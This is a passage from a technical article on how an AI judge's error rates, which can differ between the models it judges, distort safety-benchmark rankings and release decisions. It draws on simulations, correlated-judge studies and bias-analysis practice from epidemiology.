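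Changing labels at random can correct them if the flip probabilities are conditional on the judge's label rather than the true label. The original algorithm for the resin data reclassified records this way, using predictive values. In the example, 54% of the flagged responses would become harmless and 0.3% of the unflagged ones would become harmful, which leaves 200 harmful responses on average. Each model needs its own predictive values because these values depend on the model's harm rate.

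### What random flips test

Judges make random errors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a study that repeated the same comparisons 50 times per question. The verdict flipped 14% of the time on average and 56% on the worst question, which is enough to reverse close rankings. A benchmark with 100 questions, each judged once, would contain about 14 wrong outcomes. Taking the majority of 11 runs would reduce that to about five.

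A flip simulation tests whether a ranking could survive more random label errors. The test is useful for a small benchmark but becomes easier to pass as the number of prompts grows. If a simulation flips 17.1% of the labels, the share on which GPT-5.2 and the annotators disagreed, it adds noise to the difference between two models. The standard deviation of that noise is 2.5 points on one country's 450 prompts and 0.8 points on all 4,500 (author's calculation). Extra prompts do not reduce the error that arises if the judge is stricter with one model than with another.

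### Error rates that cannot be equal

The published figures for XL-SafetyBench imply that the judge's error rates differed between models. If a judge does better than chance and has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on every model, every model's judged rate must lie between those two rates. In Germany, the judged rate was 0.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 99.3% for Mistral Large 3. Equal error rates would therefore require a false-positive rate of at most 0.9% and a sensitivity of at least 99.3%, apart from sampling noise. The judge and the annotators would then disagree on at most 0.9% of responses.

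Repeating this for all seven countries with human labels gives an average disagreement of at most 3.3% (author's calculation). The actual figure was 17.1%, and sampling noise cannot explain so large a difference. Error rates that vary by country cannot explain it either, as long as they are the same for every model within a country.

This does not show which models the judge treated more strictly. The judge, GPT-5.2, comes from the same company as two of the ranked models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 mini, but no published figure shows whether that affected its verdicts. Flipping labels at one pooled rate could not show uneven strictness either. Flipping 17.1% of every model's labels would raise Sonnet's rate from 2.8% to 19% and lower Mistral's from 98.8% to 82%, without changing the expected order.

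### A simulation for many models

To redesign the check, the tester gives each model its own error rates and corrects its judged rate before ranking it. The procedure extends the two-model simulation:

1. Draw sampling error for each model's judged rate.
2. Draw a separate shift for each model, and add it to the logits of the pooled sensitivity and false-positive rate.
3. Correct each model's judged rate with its own error rates.
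4. Rank the corrected rates, and repeat many times.

The spread of the shifts should match the tester's belief about how much the shifts differ between two models. If the tester believes this difference has a standard deviation of 0.35, each model's shift needs a standard deviation of 0.35/√2, or about 0.25.

The next table applies this to four neighbouring models in XL-SafetyBench, assuming a pooled sensitivity of 83%, a false-positive rate of 17% and shifts of this size. It compares the result with that of flipping 17.1% of all labels at random (author's calculation).

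| Pair (higher judged rate first) | Judged gap, points | Order reversed by random flips | Order reversed with model-specific errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 | 2.9 | 0.8% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.7 | 0.1% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | under 0.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2 | under 0.1% | 4% |

Choi and colleagues' correlations imply more reshuffling than the random flips produce here, so their simulation must have used different flip rates or grouped the responses differently. The table still shows that errors equally likely on every model almost never reverse these pairs, while modest differences in error between models often do. A shift of 0.25 multiplies the judge's odds of flagging a response by only about 1.3.

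If the other six models keep their places, the average rank correlation with model-specific errors is still about 0.99, because most of the ten models are far apart. A tester who relied on this correlation could therefore overlook the 28% chance that Gemini 3 Flash is safer than GPT-5.4. For a ranking of many models, the tester should report how often each pair changes order and which places each model could occupy. In this example, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash would share places five to seven, counting from the safest. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise recommends sets of possible ranks instead of a single order. It also advises correcting a model's judged rate only where the labelled data cover that model and the judge is informative.

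Impossible draws are a bigger problem with many models, because one impossible correction invalidates the whole ranking. If each of ten models has an independent 5% chance of an impossible draw, the program discards about 40% of the rankings. Models with judged rates near 0% or 100% produce most of the impossible draws. The assumed false-positive rate of 17% is impossible for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the prior on that model's false-positive rate has to lie almost entirely below 2.8%. The tester may also have to leave some models unordered. Separating GPT-5.4 from Gemini 3.1 Pro with expert labels alone would take about 1,200 labels per model (author's calculation).

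### Checking with a second judge

Choi and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B judge 500 of the human-labeled responses. Gemini agreed with the annotators 80.3% of the time and Qwen 84.2%, about as often as GPT-5.2 did. Both judges are among the ten ranked models, and their agreement rates are also pooled across models.

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent five models 370 harmful requests, each in five wordings, and had Anthropic's Claude judge the responses. OpenAI's GPT-4o then re-scored 250 of the responses, spread evenly over the models and wordings. The two judges agreed on 95.2% of these, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. One flagged 21 responses and the other 19. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their main rates do not depend on one judge's calibration.

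The judges agreed less often on the responses that matter, those that at least one of them flagged. Both judges flagged 14 responses, and only one judge flagged each of another 12 (author's calculation). Most of the 95.2% agreement comes from responses that both considered safe.

The sample is also too small to show whether either judge treats one model differently from the others. It has 50 responses per model, of which about four were flagged, and four out of 50 is compatible with a rate from 3% to 19%. GPT-4o was one of the five models, so it re-scored its own responses as well as the other models'.

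Zhou and colleagues compared Claude's labels with a person's on another 185 responses and found high agreement (kappa 0.86). They report agreement separately for English, Chinese and mixed-language responses, which suits their main question of how the wording of a request changes a model's behaviour. A comparison between models would need agreement reported for each model.

### Errors that judges share

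When two judges label a response as harmful or harmless, they disagree only if exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 4.8% of responses, their average error rate is therefore at least 2.4%. It could be higher, because the judges also agree on responses that both get wrong.

Suppose a judge flags 2% of model A's responses and 4% of model B's, but the two models are equally harmful. About 200 of B's 10,000 responses are refusals that the judge wrongly flags because they repeat the dangerous request. If a second judge wrongly flags them too, it will report nearly the same two rates and agree with the first judge on almost every response. The judges would agree just as well if B really were more harmful, so their agreement doesn't show whether it is.

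Other studies suggest that such shared errors are common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, made from five openly available models with two prompt styles each, choose the better of two responses in 1,133 pairs with known answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.206. They use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as n correlated ones:

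n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

For the ten judges, this gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. Hossain and colleagues caution that the figure summarises the lost information and does not mean that 3.5 judges could replace the ten.

Ignoring the shared errors can change a conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of 100 pairs and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one set of responses. In the worst-affected category of questions, 28% of the panels showed a significant difference when the test counted all 1,000 votes as independent, but not when it counted each pair once. The figure was 22% for factual questions and at most 2% for mathematics and precise instructions. These are preference tests, so the 28% does not apply to comparisons of harm rates, but a tester who pools several judges' flags as if they were separate responses would make the same mistake.

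More accurate judges still make correlated errors. On 400 of these pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. When one of the three was wrong on a safety pair, another was wrong 72% of the time, so a second judge would have exposed only about a quarter of the first one's mistakes.

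Similar results come from other tasks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined all 92 errors that one judge made on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions. Three other judges repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with an expected 27.5%. Running one judge several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found error correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 across repeated runs of the same judge. For the smallest judge, taking the majority verdict of five runs raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Combining judges from different model families did not make their errors independent.

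A second judge is still useful when it disagrees with the first. If the gap between two models changes sign under the second judge, or if the judges disagree much more often on one model, the tester has found a problem with little extra work. The tester should run the second judge on every response and report the gap between the models and each model's disagreement rate.

The choice of second judge also matters. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models correlated only weakly with those of openly available models (0.07 on the general pairs and 0.17 on the safety pairs). A weaker judge of a different kind may therefore catch mistakes that another leading model would repeat, although it will also make more mistakes of its own.

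Experts then need to label some of each model's responses on which the judges agree, as well as those on which they differ. In the example with models A and B, both judges would have flagged all 200 misjudged refusals.

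## Reporting to decision-makers: a release test with a two-point gain

Safety and quality tests usually inform the decision whether to release a model, and a small difference in judge error can reverse that decision. In an example from Schultzberg (2026), *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a company has a new version of a customer-support agent and asks an AI judge whether each reply resolves the customer's problem correctly. The new version actually gives 65% good replies, against 63% for the old one, but the judge's labels show a loss of 0.25 points.

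As in the biology comparison, the judge gives a positive label to answers it judges good. It passes 90% of good replies from the old version but 87% of those in the new version's style, and it passes 5% of bad replies from both versions. The table gives the expected counts for 10,000 replies from each version (author's calculation).

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 6,300 | 6,500 |
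| Good replies that the judge passes | 5,670 | 5,655 |
| Bad replies that the judge passes | 185 | 175 |
| All replies that the judge passes | 5,855 | 5,830 |

If the judge had treated both versions alike, the measured gain would have been 1.7 points, which is the real gain of 2 points multiplied by a Youden's J of 0.85. But the judge's lower sensitivity on the new version makes it miss a further 3% of that version's good replies. Good replies are 65% of the total, so this lowers the new version's measured score by 1.95 points, and the measured gain becomes 1.7 − 1.95 = −0.25 points.

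The judged gain disappears if the judge's sensitivity is 2.6 points lower for the new version than for the old (1.7/0.65). The judge wrongly fails 100 of every 1,000 good replies from the old version, and the improvement would no longer show if it wrongly failed 126 of every 1,000 from the new one.

The person deciding on the release sees only the judged loss, not the real gain. That loss has its own, much smaller tipping point. If the judge wrongly fails 104 of every 1,000 good replies from the new version instead of 100, the two versions are equally good (author's calculation). Schultzberg also calculates that if the tester knew only that sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most three points between the versions, the true change could be anything from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

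A larger test makes the judged change more likely to have the wrong sign. In a variant with a real gain of 1.6 points, Schultzberg finds that the judged change is negative 58% of the time with 1,000 tasks per version. This rises to about 76% with 10,000 tasks and about 99% with 100,000 (author's calculation). Measuring the judge's error also takes many expert labels. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 87% and 90%, experts would have to label about 1,770 good replies from each version (author's calculation).

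### What the decision-maker should receive

A report to a decision-maker should show how the result could be wrong. It should give the judged gap with its sampling interval, which shows whether more prompts would help. The tipping point should be in counts, because most readers won't understand "a shift of 0.70 on the logit scale". The simulation interval should come with the source of its priors and the share of draws the program discarded. The report should also include the evidence that would change the decision.

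The sample below compares Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B on C-SafeQA's adversarial prompts, with a prior width of 0.5 for the difference in judge error. The judged rates were reconstructed from pooled error rates, so the sample illustrates the format and is not a finding about the two models.

> **Qwen3.5-397B is the provisional choice over Kimi-K2.5.** The judge flagged 27.8% of Kimi's responses and 18.4% of Qwen's to the same 8,877 prompts, a gap of 9.4 points (95% sampling interval 8.3 to 10.5). The models would be equally safe if the judge wrongly flagged 16.8% of Kimi's harmless responses and 9.1% of Qwen's, and caught 71% of Kimi's harmful responses and 55% of Qwen's. Corrected for the judge's errors, the gap is 18 points (95% simulation interval −8 to 40). Qwen was less safe in 8% of usable draws, and 3% of all draws were impossible. The priors for the judge's error rates come from audits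 of other judges, not from labels on these models' responses. Expert labels on 75 random responses per model could reverse this choice.

The tipping point has to include both of the judge's error rates here because harm is common in this test. When harm is rare, one pair of counts is usually enough. For example, if the judged rates were 2% and 4%, the tester could write that the two models would be equally safe if the judge wrongly flagged 10 of every 1,000 harmless responses from the first model and 30 of every 1,000 from the second.

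A technical appendix should include one worked calculation so that readers can check the method by hand. For this summary, the example could be the correction of Kimi's judged rate, (27.8 − 12.4)/0.511 = 30.1%. The appendix should also give the results for other prior widths.

Reporting two intervals separates sampling error from doubt about the assumptions, though testers often merge the two. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that earlier work on ranking models with AI judges counted only sampling error. They use a prior to express the assumption that a judge treats all models alike, then loosen that assumption to see how the ranking changes.

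Vossler and colleagues also prove that a better-than-chance judge with the same error rates on both models ranks them correctly when the labels are yes or no, but can rank them wrongly when there are three or more grades. Suppose a judge scores responses 0 for no harm, 1 for minor harm and 2 for severe harm. Model A gives minor harm in 10% of responses and never severe harm, while model B gives severe harm in 4% and never minor harm. A's true average is 0.10 and B's is 0.08. If the judge scores half of the minor-harm responses as 0 and makes no other errors, A's average falls to 0.05 and B's stays at 0.08, so A wrongly appears safer (author's example). A tester who reports average scores on a graded scale therefore can't rely on equal error rates to preserve the ranking. Reporting the rate of severe harm separately avoids mixing the grades.

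### Three misreadings

**Reading the simulation interval as a confidence interval.** A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples, if its assumptions hold. A simulation interval has no such guarantee, because it depends on the priors. Suppose the support company assumed equal error and tested a million tasks per version. Its corrected estimate would be a loss of 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.5 to −0.1, even though the true change is a gain of 2.0 points (author's calculation).

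Even with ten times as many prompts, the simulation interval for Kimi and Qwen would be almost as wide, because most of its width comes from the prior on the judge's errors.

**Reading a share of draws as a fact about the models.** With the same data, the 8% in the summary could be almost zero or 27%, depending on the width of the prior, so the sentence reporting it should never appear without that assumption. Readers also need to know what share of the draws was discarded. At a width of 1.0 the program discards a fifth of all draws, so 27% of the usable draws is only about 22% of all draws (author's calculation).

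A large tipping point does not prove that a result isn't due to bias. *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis* (Lash and colleagues, 2014) advises against presenting any bias analysis as proof that a bias does or does not explain a result, because the analysis depends on assumptions that the data cannot verify. Fiedler measured a 24-point difference in a judge's sensitivity for Mistral Large on biology questions, though a difference that large sounds implausible. The debate over E-values concerns the same problem. *The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis* (MacLehose, Ahern and colleagues, 2021) notes that an E-value requires the analyst to specify only some of the bias parameters.

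A tipping point calculated for one error rate also overstates the bias needed to change the result if the other rate can differ too. In the release test, a difference in sensitivity alone must reach 2.6 points to hide the gain. If the judge is stricter with the new version, passing fewer of its good replies and fewer of its bad ones, a difference of 1.7 points in each rate is enough (author's calculation). Lash and colleagues make the same criticism of tipping-point analysis in epidemiology. When several biases are possible, many combinations of them can explain a result, so a single number can't describe them all.

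### Fixing the priors before the result

An analyst who knows the result can choose a prior that supports it, even without meaning to. For Kimi and Qwen, the simulation interval reaches zero when the prior's width is about 0.35. A width of 0.3 would support the claim that Kimi is less safe, but a width of 0.4 would not. Few readers could say which width is more reasonable.

Knowing the tipping point carries the same risk. Lash and colleagues warn that once analysts know which parameter values would remove a result, they may misjudge how plausible those values are. They conclude that a tipping-point analysis may be useful only when there is a single bias to assess and the only question is whether plausible values could explain the result. This conflicts with the practical advice to start with a tipping point because it requires no prior. A tester who expects to run only the tipping-point analysis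 can still follow that advice. One who also plans a simulation should write down the priors before calculating the tipping point, or ask someone who hasn't seen it to set them.

The written plan should give the centre and width of each prior, the correlation between the models, the decision threshold and the treatment of impossible draws. Testers can fix all of this before the judge labels any response from the new model. If they compare many models, they can set the same rule for every pair, so that no pair gets a more forgiving prior.

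Part of a prior may then be impossible given the judged rates. Lash and colleagues consider this important because it can mean that the prior or the data are wrong. They allow analysts to discard a small share of impossible draws, but ask them to report how many they discarded and any change they made to the prior as a result. A tester should keep the results from the original prior next to the revised ones.

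Lash and colleagues caution that experts are often overconfident and may lean towards the answer they prefer, so analysts should read the evidence themselves instead of relying only on experts. A developer's staff have an interest in a judge that makes the new model look safe, which is a reason to have outsiders review the priors before the test.

### How costs set the threshold

A share of draws leads to a decision only when someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. Two mistakes are possible. False reassurance means releasing a model that is really less safe than the one it replaces, and a false alarm means holding back a model that is really safer. Let q be the probability that the new model is less safe, R the cost of false reassurance and A the cost of a false alarm. Releasing has an expected cost of q·R, and holding back has an expected cost of (1 − q)·A. Releasing is cheaper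 when

q < A / (A + R)

If false reassurance is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. Choosing a conventional limit such as 5% implies that false reassurance is 19 times as bad, whether or not the decision-maker intends that.

A tester can usually also collect expert labels before deciding. Suppose that false reassurance carries a loss of 100 units, a false alarm 10, and collecting enough labels to settle the question 2. Releasing at once is best only when q is below 2%, and holding back at once is best only when q is above 80%. Between those values, labelling first is best. For Qwen as the replacement for Kimi, q is 8% under the prior in the summary. The expected loss is 8 units for switching at once, 9.2 for staying with Kimi, and 2 for labelling (author's calculation). A decision-maker who looked only at the 9% threshold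 would switch without checking, even though labelling first has the lowest expected loss.

Schultzberg's rule for product releases has the same three outcomes. A company can ship a change, drop it ("kill"), or run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the company compares results. Under the rule, the company ships a change only if the probability that it fails to help users is at most a chosen limit, and drops it only if the probability that it helps is at most the same limit. The company estimates these probabilities from past changes that have both judged gains and A/B test results. In Schultzberg's main illustration, with a limit of 10%, the company would ship a change with a judged gain above 2.94 points and drop one with a judged loss above 3.02 points. It would ship 14% of changes, drop 6%, and run A/B tests on the other 80%.

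In that illustration, the two-point gain in the release test would therefore go to an A/B test even if the judge had measured it perfectly. The threshold rises as the judged gain becomes a weaker predictor of the real outcome. Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline changes from the news site Upworthy, with an AI judge scoring how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The judge's scores were precise but explained only about 2% of the variation in how the changes affected clicks. The calculated threshold was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so no change could ship without a test. A safety judge's flags could be just as precise and still predict harm in use poorly, and the tester would learn this only from outcomes or more careful labels.

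Limits on risk are also less exact than they look, because the company has to estimate them. In simulations with a limit of 5%, the actual rate of wrong releases exceeded the limit in 20% of runs with 100 past changes and in 6% of runs with 400.

Schultzberg also points out that once a company ships changes based on the judge's ratings alone, it stops collecting real outcomes for those changes, so it won't notice if the judge becomes less reliable. The remedy is to keep A/B testing a random share of the changes that the rule would ship. Safety tests have the same problem, and a safety team can address it by having experts label random responses from models that the judge has rated clearly safe.

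### Good practice in epidemiology

Lash and colleagues regard bias analysis as essential when a report recommends an action and plausible biases could change the decision. Their example is the link between childhood leukaemia and magnetic fields in the home. By the early 2000s, more than a dozen studies had found a weak link, with exposed children having about 1.7 times the risk of others. Pooling the studies gave an interval of 1.3 to 2.3 for this relative risk, and some groups called for expensive measures such as moving power lines. A probabilistic bias analysis produced intervals that could easily include no effect, along with effects so large that they contradicted data on how common the disease was. Lash and colleagues conclude that decision-makers should have given the pooled result less weight.

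They consider bias analysis unnecessary when sampling error alone leaves the question open. With 1,000 tasks per version, the interval for the judged change in the release test runs from −4.6 to +4.1 points (author's calculation). This result cannot support a decision in either direction, so there is no need to model the judge's errors.

When analysts do carry out a bias analysis, the 2014 paper asks them to:

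- state the objective and the equation that links the measured data to the corrected result
- give the source of every prior, with reasons for rejecting the alternatives they considered
- vary the centre and spread of the priors
- check the whole distribution of results for odd shapes, instead of looking only at the median and the interval
- report every analysis they ran, including the uninteresting ones
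- publish the code

An interpretation should state the assumptions first, then explain how the analysis changes the conclusion. Lash and colleagues also recommend naming the measurement that would reduce the uncertainty most. They advise spending a substantial part of a study's budget on validation, even if the study must be smaller. For a model comparison, this usually means fewer prompts and more expert labels.

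Some of the same researchers later wrote *Bias Analysis Gone Bad* (Lash, Ahern and colleagues, 2021), which describes how three published bias analyses could have been better. The common faults were poorly chosen parameter values, little exploration of the range of uncertainty, and the lack of a clear model of the bias, a worked calculation and computing code. The researchers accuse nobody of bad motives and think that misuse is mostly unintentional, but they don't rule out deliberate attempts to mislead. They also think expectations about how to present a bias analysis will stay unsettled until more researchers carry one out. Greenland's invited commentary, *Dealing With the Inevitable Deficiencies of Bias Analysis—and All Analyses*, extends the criticism to statistical analysis in general.

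Quantitative bias analysis is rare even where it would be useful. *Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials* reviewed about 180 trials that compared treated patients with people from outside the trial, a design prone to bias. Only two included a quantitative bias analysis. Neither specified its method clearly, and only one gave the source of its parameters. Most researchers discuss bias in words, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) urges them to replace these comments with numerical estimates.

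### Guidance from regulators and for AI judges

Drug regulators have begun to include bias analysis in their guidance. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree common standards, has a guideline called M14 on using health records and similar data to study the safety of medicines. The final text discusses quantitative bias analysis at greater length than the 2024 draft, according to The Evidence Base's *ICH M14 implementation advances*. EMA's *ICH M14 Guideline on general principles on planning, designing, analysing, and reporting* (2025) took effect in the European Union on 18 March 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its final version on 4 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Releases New Guidance on Real-World Drug Safety Studies*.

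A separate guidance document, FDA's *Real-World Data* (2024), covers health records and insurance claims, where a wrong diagnosis code is like a judge's wrong label. McDermott Will & Emery's *Real-World Data Back in the Spotlight at FDA*, a law firm's summary, notes that the final version recommends quantitative methods for showing whether and how misclassification affects a study. The effort a company puts into validation should depend on how certain the answer has to be and how much misclassification could change the conclusion. AI testers could adopt this principle by collecting more expert labels for a comparison that will decide a release than for one that will only be reported in a table.

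It is unconfirmed whether the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the UK AI Security Institute asks testers to report a judge's errors separately for each model, so testers should not cite either body as requiring it.

Fiedler has proposed a checklist for reports that use AI judges, though it is one researcher's recommendation and not an official standard. Fiedler recommends that testers state whether and how they corrected the judge's results, whether they used the same validation labels for every model, and which sources of randomness the intervals cover. They should also report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J and, when comparing models, the difference in J between them with an interval. If these figures look bad, testers should weaken the claim rather than search for the estimator that gives the most favourable answer.

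The checklist does not include a tipping point, priors or discarded draws, so a tester would have to add them. The difference in J is a weak safeguard by itself, as Microsoft's two equally safe systems with the same J showed. A report needs to give each model's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and the number of labels used to estimate each rate.
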